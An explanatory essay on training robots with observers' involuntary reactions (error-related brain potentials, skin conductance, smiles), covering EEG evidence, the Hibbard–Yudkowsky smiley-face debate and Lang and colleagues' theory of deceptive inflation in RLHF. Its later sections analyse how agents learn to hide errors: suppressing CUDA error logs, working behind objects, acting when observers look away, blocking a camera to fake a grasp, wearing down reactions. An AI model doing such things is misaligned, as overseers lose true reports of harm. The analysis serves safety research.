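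Gu and colleagues used brain scans to compare responses to unexpected money and unexpected electric shocks. Activity in three regions followed the prediction error in the same direction for both, and no region showed the pattern that the "worse than expected" theory requires. However, the anterior cingulate cortex, where many researchers locate the source of the voltage dip, was more active after expected outcomes than after unexpected ones. Brain scans also don't measure the dip itself, so this is only indirect evidence about ErrPs.

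Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the dip. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks* points out that studies that average the voltage over a period tend to find that the dip depends on whether the outcome is good or bad, while studies that measure from one peak to the next tend to find that it depends on whether the outcome was expected. Many studies also subtract the response to gains from the response to losses. The result can look like a signal of bad outcomes even if every surprise causes a dip, as long as losses cause a slightly deeper one.

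The most likely explanation is that several signals overlap. *Novelty is not surprise* reports that surprise, novelty and reward each contribute separately to the EEG at around 300 milliseconds. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* found that unexpected feedback deepened the dip when it was immediate but not when delayed. If the same holds for observers of robots, an ErrP would be a poor guide to damage that people discover only later.

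An ErrP might therefore penalize a learning agent for a welcome surprise, such as a robot finding a better route. The decoder can make this problem worse if errors were rare in its training recordings, because it may have learned partly to recognize rare events.

### When errors are the common case

*Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018) separated errors from rare events by making errors common. In a room-sized virtual-reality display, 25 people saw a virtual arm as if it were attached to their own shoulder. The arm reached for a glass 100 times and missed 70 times. Successful and failed reaches were identical for the first 700 milliseconds and differed only in the last 300. If the brain were responding to rarity, the response should have followed the 30 successful grasps.

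The brain's error response followed the misses instead. In the tenth of a second after the movement ended, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp averaged 1.76 microvolts after misses and 3.54 after grasps, the usual relative dip for errors. Theta activity, a brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second that often strengthens after errors, rose 7% above its baseline after misses and fell 8% below it after grasps. In *Electrocortical underpinnings of error monitoring in health and pathology*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Pezzetta reports that this difference remained when the researchers removed the part of the signal locked in time to the event, so theta was not just another measure of the same dip.

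Rarity did affect a different brain signal. Alpha activity, a somewhat faster rhythm that weakens when something draws a person's attention, fell 24% at the back of the head after the rare grasps and only 3% after the common misses.

In a related behavioral experiment in *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, people saw a supposed partner's results on a letter task and then did the task themselves. They responded more slowly after the partner's errors than after correct answers, even when the partner was wrong 80% of the time.

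These results are good evidence that rarity alone does not explain the response, but they do not rule out expectation. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* suggests that people may generally expect a simple everyday action to succeed. A lifetime of picking up glasses could easily outweigh 100 trials in which a virtual hand mostly fails. People have no such history with an unfamiliar robot, so they may come to expect its failures more quickly.

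The first-person view may also have strengthened the response. Participants who felt more in control of the arm had a deeper dip after misses. *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness* describes a similar experiment with mugs, in which the early signs of error detection appeared when the arm seemed to be the participant's own, but not when participants watched someone else's avatar. Watching a robot is closer to watching someone else's avatar.

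The 2022 experiment by Somon and colleagues was more like ordinary supervision. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft choose whether to pass obstacles on the left or the right, and it chose wrongly in 40% of 300 trials. The researchers expected a larger voltage response to errors but found a smaller one. Theta activity was higher after errors, as in the virtual-reality study. A decoder that looks for the usual voltage pattern could fail on such a task, even though the EEG contains information about errors.

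On balance, the evidence suggests that an ErrP depends on both surprise and failure to reach a goal, in proportions that vary with the task. But failure to reach a goal is not the same as harm. The missed glass hurt no one, and the researchers had told participants what the arm was supposed to do. If the hand had picked up the glass but scratched the table underneath, this experiment gives no reason to think participants would have reacted to the scratch unless they noticed it.

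### What error awareness adds

The brain can respond to an error that the person does not notice. When people make mistakes themselves, the early dip peaks after about 80 milliseconds, and many researchers believe it appears whether or not the person is aware of the mistake. A positive wave follows at roughly 350 to 500 milliseconds. According to the 2017 review by Somon and colleagues, this wave varies with whether the person is aware of the error and how much the error matters to them.

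Yin, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*, looked for the difference in 20 students. The students saw the scrambled parts of a Chinese character and decided whether the parts could form a real one. In half the puzzles, the researchers had altered one part, such as by adding or removing a stroke, so that the correct answer was no. On average, students missed the change in 38 puzzles and noticed it in 40.

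Between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the puzzle appeared, the voltage was more negative for overlooked changes than for intact puzzles, although the students had answered "yes" to both. Between 900 and 1,200 milliseconds, the positive wave was largest for changes the students noticed. Yin and colleagues conclude that the brain detected errors the students were unaware of.

This is suggestive, but the early response was also larger for overlooked changes than for noticed ones. A simple error detector should have responded to both. The response may instead reflect the difficulty of fitting the altered part into a familiar character. Also, the students were solving puzzles rather than watching a machine, and the altered stroke was on their screen.

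The later wave is closer to what a person could report, but events other than errors also produce it. In the virtual-reality study by Pezzetta and colleagues, it averaged 5.48 microvolts after misses and 5.22 after successful grasps, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that participants found both events important, the misses because the arm failed and the grasps because they were rare. A decoder that relies on the later wave may therefore detect that the person noticed something important, but not whether it was good or bad.

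An observer can also notice an error without knowing its consequences. For example, they may see a robot put a bottle on the wrong shelf and not react strongly, because they don't know that the bottle contains something dangerous.

### Arousal and facial expressions

Skin conductance is even less specific, because it reflects how strongly a person is aroused, not whether the arousal is pleasant. If a robot catches a falling cup, the observer's relief and delight may raise skin conductance much as a broken cup would, and an alarm reward would then penalize the catch. Some healthy people also show almost no skin conductance response to anything, so an agent trained on their reactions would receive a high reward for nearly everything it did.

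Faces carry information about whether a feeling is pleasant, but people can also smile out of frustration. Cui and colleagues also cite research that treats expressions as tools for managing social interactions. On this view, a smile after a mistake may be meant to reassure a companion, and a frown may be meant to ask for help. An expression can then depend on who else is in the room as well as on what the robot did. People also react to things unrelated to the robot, such as a message on their phone.

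Researchers have nevertheless used smiles as a reward. According to Cui and colleagues, Zadok and colleagues predicted how likely a person was to smile during a task and steered the agent toward behavior that made smiling more likely, which helped the agent explore. Their method is a small-scale version of a proposal that started an argument more than two decades ago.

### The argument over machines trained on human happiness

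In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard proposed giving future machines an inborn love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recognizer into more intelligent machines, using people's happiness as positive reinforcement and their unhappiness as negative reinforcement. The negative reinforcement closely resembles an alarm reward.

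Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warned that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn behavior that killed unhappy people. He also wanted machines to predict people's future happiness and quality of life, including health and wealth, instead of relying only on momentary expressions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that the machine could satisfy its reward without helping anyone. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he argued that it could do so with a drug that causes euphoria or with enormous numbers of tiny mannequins. He expected the machine to seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people. He later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

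Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could build a recognizer that read expressions better than people do.

In his essay "Magical Categories," Yudkowsky answered that a machine's intelligence does not determine which category it learns. If its training photographs show smiles, frowns, cats and boats, many different rules will sort them all correctly, and some of those rules count a microscopic smiley face as a smile. People reject such rules because they know what they want the machine to do, but the photographs don't contain that knowledge. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story, which may not be true, about a neural network trained to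 find camouflaged tanks. All its photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days, so it learned to recognize cloudy weather instead.

He then supposes that Hibbard's recognizer identifies exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful, it can force their faces into permanent smiles.

Hibbard's reply is reasonable about the smiley faces, since a good recognizer could learn to exclude them. But it does not address the argument about a perfect recognizer, because a correctly identified smile can still have the wrong cause. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a related flaw, which was that the machine would get more reward by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot, and he replaced his proposal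 with a different design.

The problem can arise even with today's robot arms and simulated cars, which cannot reshape people's faces. If an arm hides an error, the observer is calm, and a perfect decoder will correctly detect that calm. Wearing down someone's reactions would be a mild case of the flaw Hibbard admitted, since it changes the person instead of the behavior they dislike. An alarm reward is also easier to satisfy than Hibbard's, because it requires only the absence of a reaction, while Hibbard's requires signs of happiness.

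### The case for using these signals

Even so, involuntary reactions can provide information that is hard to get otherwise. They can come before an accident, as in the wine-glass and simulated-car experiments, so an agent can learn from a near miss.

The warning sometimes comes too late. In the virtual-reality study, theta activity differed significantly only after the arm had missed the glass, not during the 300 milliseconds when it was veering away. The advantage is probably greatest for dangers that develop slowly enough for a person to see them coming.

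Involuntary reactions are also harder to fake than ratings. People may give a robot a good rating out of politeness or press a button without thinking, but an ErrP begins before they have time to decide how to respond. Some signals are easier to control than others. Anyone can put on a smile, and people can raise their skin conductance by taking a deep breath or recalling something upsetting. They can also avoid an ErrP by looking away. Feedback that is harder to fake is more honest, but the agent can still influence what the observer sees.

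Finally, a reaction may reveal something the person would not report. They may have forgotten a brief near miss by the time anyone asks, or be unable to explain what seemed wrong. If early brain responses register errors without awareness, an EEG could pick up mistakes that the observer would sincerely deny seeing. This would work only for errors that reach the observer's senses. The altered characters in the puzzle experiment were in full view, but the brain cannot respond to a cup that cracks silently behind a cereal box.

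## Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

People who give deliberate feedback can also miss harm such as a cracked cup, because they can judge only what they know about an agent's behavior. Training on their judgments may therefore favor behavior that merely looks good. Lang, Foote and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

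The theory covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People look at pairs of attempts at a task and choose the better one. A program works out a reward function that would explain their choices, and the agent learns to maximize it. RLHF doesn't measure people's bodily reactions, but the theory defines exactly what can go wrong when a reward depends on appearances, as an alarm reward does.

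### What the agent learns to maximize

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including what the person cannot see. An attempt is a sequence of states. Its true value is the discounted sum of the rewards the person would give those states if they knew everything about them.

The agent has access to the state, but the person receives only an observation of it, such as a line in a log file. Different states can produce the same observation.

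From the observations, the person forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each attempt that might have taken place. The belief can be badly wrong. The theory requires only that the probabilities add up to 1. The person then judges an attempt by averaging over everything they think may have happened:

apparent value = sum of (probability of each possible attempt × its true value)

When they compare attempts A and B, they choose A with probability

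P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (apparent value of A − apparent value of B)))

where β sets how consistently they pick the one that looks better. If β is 1 and A looks better by 2 points, they choose A about 88% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic model, because real people make further mistakes.

If the person sees everything, an attempt's apparent value equals its true value, so with enough comparisons the program can recover the true value of every attempt, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If the person sees only part of what happened, the program recovers the apparent values instead, so standard RLHF trains the agent to maximize how good its behavior looks on average.

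The one exception is a person who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Their overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, even if they see nothing. For example, someone who knows that a robot arm cracks one cup in ten behind a box can lower their rating of every attempt to account for this. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic, and they are especially unlikely to hold during training, when the policy keeps changing.

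### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The person can overestimate or underestimate the value of an attempt. The overestimation error is the amount by which the attempt's apparent value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short. Each is zero otherwise. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these errors over everything it does.

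Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the one with the highest true value:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference policy and also a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true value.

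Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy scores better and people overrate it more, even without any intention to deceive. Overjustification is less intuitive, because the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on the past week, but the student spends the whole hour proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan.

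Their main theorem connects the two definitions to training. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the person chooses as described above, and that the program has unlimited comparisons. If a policy looks best but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

The proof is short. For every attempt, and so for every policy on average,

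overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent value − true value

The policy that looks best has an apparent value at least as high as the truly best policy's, but a lower true value. Its apparent value minus its true value is therefore larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the policy that looks best must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation than the truly best one. Higher overestimation amounts to deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation, together with the lower true value, amounts to overjustification.

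Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality under which a worse policy can look best only if the errors in its favor are at least as large as the true value it loses.

The theorem sorts failures into types but doesn't predict how often they occur. An error in the person's estimate causes a failure only if it changes which policy looks best. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the person overrates an action because it looks the same as a better one, but it is still the best choice available because attempts at the better one usually go wrong.

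### When hiding an error message pays

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics processors. The person sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA with normal logging, install it with error messages suppressed, or stop after the drivers.

Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points, because the person dislikes hidden failures. If the agent suppresses errors, the log still shows a successful installation, but after a failed one it looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

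Suppose that a person who sees such a log believes with probability p that it conceals a failure. Its apparent value is

1 − p × (5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log leaves a total of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding failures therefore pays whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is about 0.83. A person who is 80% sure that the agent hid a failure will still rate the log slightly higher (−3.8) than one that shows a failure (−4), because there is some chance that nothing went wrong. If the person dislikes hidden failures no more than visible ones, so that r is 0, hiding a failure earns a higher rating unless the person is certain that the agent hid it.

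With a 50% chance that the installation works, r = 1 and p = 0.5, the paper's formulas give:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors, an example of deceptive inflation. This policy loses 0.5 points of true value but gains 1.5 points from the person's overestimate.

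Greater suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a true value of 1. But if the person is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. Installing with normal logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, and suppressing errors has an apparent value of about −2.9. The agent therefore learns overjustification, attempting an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy.

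In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so silence can mean either a successful installation or no attempt. The agent can prove that it succeeded by producing a long log, which the person finds annoying. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the long log, installing NumPy with normal logging is actually best, but the agent never learns to do this under RLHF. It learns to skip NumPy and still get credit if the person thinks silence is more than 30% likely to mean success, and to produce the long log if the person thinks it is less likely than that.

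Agents can also learn to hide bad luck. In another example, each attempt begins in either a bad state or a good one, and the person can't tell which. An agent that begins in the bad state can finish at once, or it can pass through the good state first and collect the reward there. The detour takes an extra step, which reveals to the person that the attempt began badly. If the bad state is bad enough, RLHF trains the agent to finish at once and give up the reward, because the person then can't rule out that the attempt began well.

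Lang and colleagues also simulated both software examples, using a simulated person who chose exactly as the theory describes. The program learned rewards from all 28 pairs of attempts and then found the best policy for those rewards. They tested four combinations of success rate and belief, and standard RLHF chose a wrong policy in each. When they varied the person's belief and the penalty, the agent switched between hiding errors and reporting them where the formula predicts, except at four settings in the NumPy example. These results show that the mathematics describes the algorithm well. They aren't evidence about how real people judge agents, although other researchers have trained language models that mislead human evaluators.

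### What feedback leaves open even when the belief is known

A person can't always solve the problem by answering differently. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action never gets the highest average reward, however the person chooses. That action usually leads to a good outcome but occasionally to a visibly worse one. A second action always leads to an outcome that looks as good but isn't, and a third always leads to the visibly worse outcome. If outcomes that look good get the higher reward, the second action does best because it never visibly fails, and if they get the lower reward, the third does best.

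The program could instead take the person's belief into account. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the program accounts for their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that they like grasping and reward grasping from then on.

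In the simulated tests by Lang and colleagues, a program given the person's belief found the best policy in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to rule this out.

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback reveals only the average of the rewards for the two cases, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Suppose the person considers them equally likely and the true reward for each is 10. Rewards of 8 for a normal success and 12 for a success with errors suppressed would lead the person to make exactly the same choices. With those incorrect rewards, a 50% chance of success and r = 1, suppressing errors is worth 4 points and normal logging 2.5. A program that infers these rewards will train the agent to hide its failures,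 even though it models the person's belief perfectly.

Lang and colleagues call what remains open the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the true values that could come from some reward function and that averages to zero under each belief the person might form. In the notation of linear algebra, it is

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

where B turns true values into apparent ones and Γ turns rewards for states into values for attempts. If this set contains only zero, feedback settles the true values up to a constant, and a small mistake about the person's belief causes only a small mistake in the result. The NumPy example is of this kind. If the set contains anything else, more comparisons of the same kind can't remove the ambiguity. In one of the three successful tests the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues put the success down to luck.

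People don't really keep track of probabilities for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole:

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × how much the person values it)

apparent value = sum of (believed amount of each feature × how much the person values it)

In one example, an evaluator rates pieces of code but never notices a security hole in any of them. The ratings then contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes security holes, and a reward function that favors holes fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a hole is enough to fix this. The program can compare its rating with that of a piece whose hole the evaluator missed, work out how much the evaluator dislikes holes, and apply the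 same penalty to the missed one.

This is encouraging because the evaluator doesn't have to notice every error. But the program has to know which code contains a hole, what the evaluator believed about each piece, and which features the evaluator cares about. Lang and Forré show that a rough model of the evaluator can replace the exact one if it is flexible enough to represent the evaluator's true values and feedback and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from large pretrained AI models but have not tested this. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand do not transfer to open-ended tasks.

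### From stated preferences to alarm

None of these papers discusses alarm rewards, so applying the theory to them is an inference. It begins with two scores for the same attempt:

true score = task reward − harm

measured score = task reward − w × alarm

The measured score is the usual alarm reward, and harm is in the same units as the task reward. The difference between the scores is

measured score − true score = harm − w × alarm

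If this is positive, the reward overrates the attempt, as when an arm cracks a cup behind a cereal box. If it is negative, the reward underrates the attempt, as when a safe but unfamiliar shortcut frightens the observer. The rest of the theory translates as follows:

| RLHF with partial observation | Alarm reward |
|---|---|
| The person chooses the better of two attempts | A decoder scores the observer's reactions during one attempt |
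| Apparent value depends on what the person believes happened | Alarm depends on what the observer perceives and expects, and on how responsive they are |
| Overestimation error | Harm that alarm doesn't fully penalize |
| Underestimation error | Alarm beyond what the harm justifies |
| Deceptive inflation | A higher score, with more unpenalized harm |
| Overjustification | Less unjustified alarm, at the expense of the true score |

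The proof of the theorem also applies to alarm rewards, since it needs only two scores for each policy and an agent that maximizes the wrong one. It doesn't require the observer to hold a belief. The assumption that each state always produces the same observation is also unnecessary here. Lang and colleagues use it to show that RLHF learns the apparent values, but the designer of an alarm reward gives the agent the measured score directly.

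So if the policy with the highest measured score isn't truly best, it must cause more unpenalized harm or less unjustified alarm than a truly best policy. How likely this is depends on the agent and its surroundings. A robot arm that can't hide anything may have the same best policy under the measured and true scores.

#### Unseen harm

A person who compares logs can rate an agent lower when output is suspiciously missing. In the CUDA example, a person who is suspicious enough removes the agent's incentive to hide errors. An ErrP protects much less against hiding, because the observer's brain can't respond to a cup that cracks unseen, even if the observer distrusts the arm.

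Suppose the agent in the CUDA example were also penalized for alarming someone who watched the log. An error message would alarm the observer, and a log without one would not. Even if the task reward correctly recorded that CUDA was missing in both cases, the agent could avoid the alarm penalty by suppressing the message. Hiding the error would therefore increase its total reward whenever the alarm penalty had a weight above zero, whereas the person in the original example could remove the incentive to hide by being suspicious enough.

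Slower signals might reflect some suspicion. An observer who distrusts the arm may become tense whenever it reaches behind the box, and their skin conductance may rise. The arm would then lose the same amount of reward for reaching there whether or not it broke anything. This would train it to stay in view, which could be a problem if the task requires reaching behind the box.

The example with three actions suggests another way that training can favor hidden harm. An arm that works carefully in full view will still slip occasionally and alarm the observer, so if the task reward is the same, it scores lower than a careless arm that works behind the box and never causes alarm. This is true even if the careless arm does far more damage, and raising the weight on alarm only widens the gap in scores.

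#### Costly reassurance

For an agent trained on observers' reactions, the counterpart of overjustification is to reassure the observer conspicuously. A robot arm might take long detours around every glass, slow down whenever the observer looks at it, or lift each cup into view to show that it is intact. Like the long NumPy log, this behavior improves the observer's impression but makes the work worse.

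Some reassurance is worthwhile because being startled is unpleasant. Even a fully informed observer might accept a slower robot if it startled them less. In that case, an unnecessary fright can be a small harm by the definition used here. Reassurance becomes overjustification when it leaves the observer worse off than the fright would have.

Engineers will usually notice this problem more easily than unseen harm, because the robot becomes visibly slow. But they may misread the slowness, since a robot that spends half its time showing that it is careful can look like one that needs that time to work safely.

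### Where the translation fails

The most basic difference is that alarm isn't an estimate of value. In the theory, a person who sees everything judges every attempt correctly apart from random inconsistency, so full visibility removes the problem. Removing boxes and blind spots from a room would prevent hiding, but an alarm reward could still be wrong because people also react to good surprises and their reactions may not reflect how serious a mistake is.

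#### Whole attempts and single moments

The theory assumes that people compare complete attempts, so they can let a good outcome excuse a worrying moment and give one large loss more weight than several small ones. An alarm reward instead adds up reactions as they occur. If the arm nearly drops a glass but recovers, the observer's reaction has already lowered the reward. The total also depends on how the harm is spread over time, since several changes that are each too small to notice may cause no alarm.

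Reactions also can't reflect consequences that appear after them. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this problem from partial observability, because a person may see everything an AI system does and still mispredict how it will affect them.

However, feedback at single moments can make learning faster. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit. With four digits and ten options for each, someone who hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries, compared with up to 10,000 for someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right. Immediate reactions could speed up a robot's learning in the same way, but they would also help it learn which of its errors people notice.

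#### People who change

Lang and colleagues assume that the person's internal state does not change, so the same observations always lead to the same belief and the same apparent value. This assumption rules out habituation, tiredness and growing distrust.

Kausik and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person has a hidden internal state, such as being amused or frustrated, which depends on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. At each step where the person gives feedback,

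satisfaction = r(state of the world, internal state, action)

and the agent receives only a noisy signal of that satisfaction, such as a thumbs up or down. It never observes the internal state. The model allows both comparisons and scores for single attempts, and people can give feedback several times during an attempt. This makes it a closer match for reactions measured as they happen.

They show that an agent can do badly forever if it chooses actions from the current state alone, because the person's response depends on the past. For alarm rewards, this suggests that only an agent with a record of earlier reactions could learn to time its actions to the observer's mood. However, their learning guarantees assume that the person's internal state follows from the visible history by a fixed rule. A real observer's alertness also depends on things the agent has no record of, such as how well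 they slept.

A more serious limitation for the question of harm is that the model treats the observer's satisfaction at the time as the real goal. If repeated near misses make the observer indifferent, they are more satisfied after the next one, so a policy that made them indifferent can count as an improvement. In the theory of Lang and colleagues, a near miss stays equally bad, but the observer can't become indifferent. A model of an agent that wears down an observer's reactions would need both a fixed measure of harm and an observer who changes. Even that model would be incomplete if the observer's considered preferences changed along with their reactions.

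#### What the observer looks at

Finally, the theory assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world. This covers an arm that blocks the view, because the arm's position is part of the state. It doesn't cover what the agent tells the person, so Lang and colleagues leave out cases such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. A robot that announces "all clear" after breaking something would be a similar case.

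It also leaves out attention, unless the state includes the observer. The same near miss produces a different observation if the person is looking at a phone. Adding the direction of the person's gaze to the state fixes this omission, and it also shows that an agent may not need a box to hide behind. An agent that can detect where someone is looking can wait until they look away, or draw their attention elsewhere if it is able to attract it.

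## Hiding errors from the observer

Waiting until the observer looks away is one way to hide an error. In the sense used here, an agent hides its errors when it lowers the chance that the observer perceives them without lowering the chance that they happen. The two chances multiply:

chance of a perceived error = chance of an error × chance that the observer perceives it

Suppose a robot arm makes 10 errors in 100 movements and the observer perceives 8 of them. If the arm reduces its errors to 5, the observer perceives 4. If it still makes 10 but works where the observer perceives only 40% of them, the observer also perceives 4. If the reactions are equally strong, an alarm reward rises by the same amount in both cases, but the arm does twice as much harm in the second.

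An error can escape the observer in three ways:

| Kind of hiding | Example | Why there is little or no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Out of sight | The arm cracks a cup behind a cereal box | Nothing about the error reaches the observer's senses |
| In sight but unattended | The arm cracks a cup on the open table while the observer reads a message | The observer's attention is elsewhere |
| Seen but not recognized | The arm puts a wooden bowl in the dishwasher | The observer doesn't know that this will ruin the bowl |

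### Hiding without intent

An agent trained by reward can hide errors without wanting others to miss them, although the word "hide" usually implies that aim. Lang and colleagues study deception that results from feedback on partial observations, and they distinguish it from accounts that require an intention to deceive. Hiding errors for a higher score is normally a case of what they call deceptive inflation.

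Selection alone can make things harder for an observer to detect. *CamoEvo* (Hancock and Troscianko, 2022) describes a camouflage experiment in which a program starts with 24 patterned triangles and places them one at a time on photographs of scrubland, leaf litter or spring vegetation. A volunteer has up to 15 seconds to find and click on each triangle. The program deletes the patterns that people find fastest and breeds new ones from those that take longest. Over 15 generations, the triangles became significantly harder to find on all three backgrounds, even though they had no goals and no information about the volunteers.

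An alarm reward similarly makes behavior that provokes less reaction more common. But the volunteers were searching on purpose, and the program was built to produce camouflage. A robot arm also has a task to complete, so its reward doesn't only favor going unnoticed.

An alarm reward can teach an agent to hide errors only if four conditions hold. The agent must be able to affect what the observer perceives, and errors the observer doesn't perceive must cause no reaction. Hiding errors must also be easier for the agent than avoiding them, and the agent must come across hiding while trying out different actions during training.

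### Control over what people see

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early use of RLHF in which evaluators compared short video clips of a robot. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Lang and Forré use the robot hand as an illustration.

The hand hid the gap behind it, so the evaluators couldn't see the failure and misread what they could see. The developers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

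The agent in this result was trained on deliberate choices by evaluators who saw only a video. A robot arm working in front of an observer may also be able to hide errors, since its body or objects on the table can block the view. In other settings the agent doesn't have to block the view, because the observer may not be watching. Cui and colleagues note that the observers of their taxi kept their attention on it, whereas people outside the laboratory are often busy with their own tasks.

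### Reactions to errors that people don't notice

Errors in plain view are a harder case than silent ones out of sight, because people may take in more than they report.

In a well-known experiment, people count basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit walks through the scene. About half say afterwards that they noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many have taken it to mean that these people didn't see the gorilla at all.

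*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested that interpretation in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, participants judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% answered correctly, while guessing would have given 50%. If those who didn't know the side guessed, about 27% knew it. Participants were also cautious about saying they had noticed something, so some who said they hadn't were only unsure.

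So people can retain some information about events they deny noticing. But the red line wasn't an error, and being able to guess its position is very different from being alarmed by it.

Studies of people's own mistakes are more relevant here. In an experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, the early dip in voltage was as large after unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. According to *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, the belief that the dip doesn't depend on awareness rested largely on this experiment.

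Later results are mixed. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, also found no significant difference in the dip between noticed and unnoticed errors, but theta activity was stronger after the noticed ones. *Error awareness and the insula* cites other experiments in which people were less likely to notice an error when the dip was smaller.

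The later positive wave depends more clearly on awareness. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011) asked 14 adults to press a second key whenever they noticed they had made a mistake. The wave did not appear after mistakes they missed. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) reported in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that awareness does not require the early dip.

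A decoder that relies on the later wave would therefore probably miss unnoticed errors, while one that relies on the early dip might catch some of them. But even the early dip may not reveal unnoticed errors when a person is watching a robot, because an observer has only what they see, hear or feel of the robot's movement, whereas someone who presses the wrong key has information from their own. The premise that unperceived errors cause no reaction is therefore almost certain for errors out of sight, and a reasonable approximation for errors that people overlook in plain view.

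### Workload and trust

Attention also affects how strongly people react to errors they do notice. In the mental-arithmetic experiment mentioned earlier (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*), 24 people steered an industrial robot arm by its handles toward targets on a screen while adding or subtracting one-, two- or three-digit numbers. In a third of the trials, the arm suddenly stopped at an invisible obstacle and the screen went black.

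Both the early dip and the later wave shrank as the arithmetic got harder. Participants probably still noticed the errors but reacted less, since an arm stopping in their hands while the screen turned black would have been hard to miss. John and colleagues instead interpret the smaller responses as reduced awareness of errors, though they acknowledge that they didn't measure awareness.

A gentler stop may also explain part of the decline in brain responses. When the arithmetic was harder, participants pushed the arm with less force and moved it more slowly, which made the stop gentler, and weaker pushing went with weaker brain responses. John and colleagues report that both responses were still statistically significant at the highest workload, but the test statistic they give for the later wave at that level (t = 1.08, with 23 degrees of freedom) is too small to be significant.

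The experiment measured people's reactions, not an agent's learning. If its main finding holds for observers, an agent will lose less reward for an error during a busy moment than for the same error during a quiet one, even when the observer sees both.

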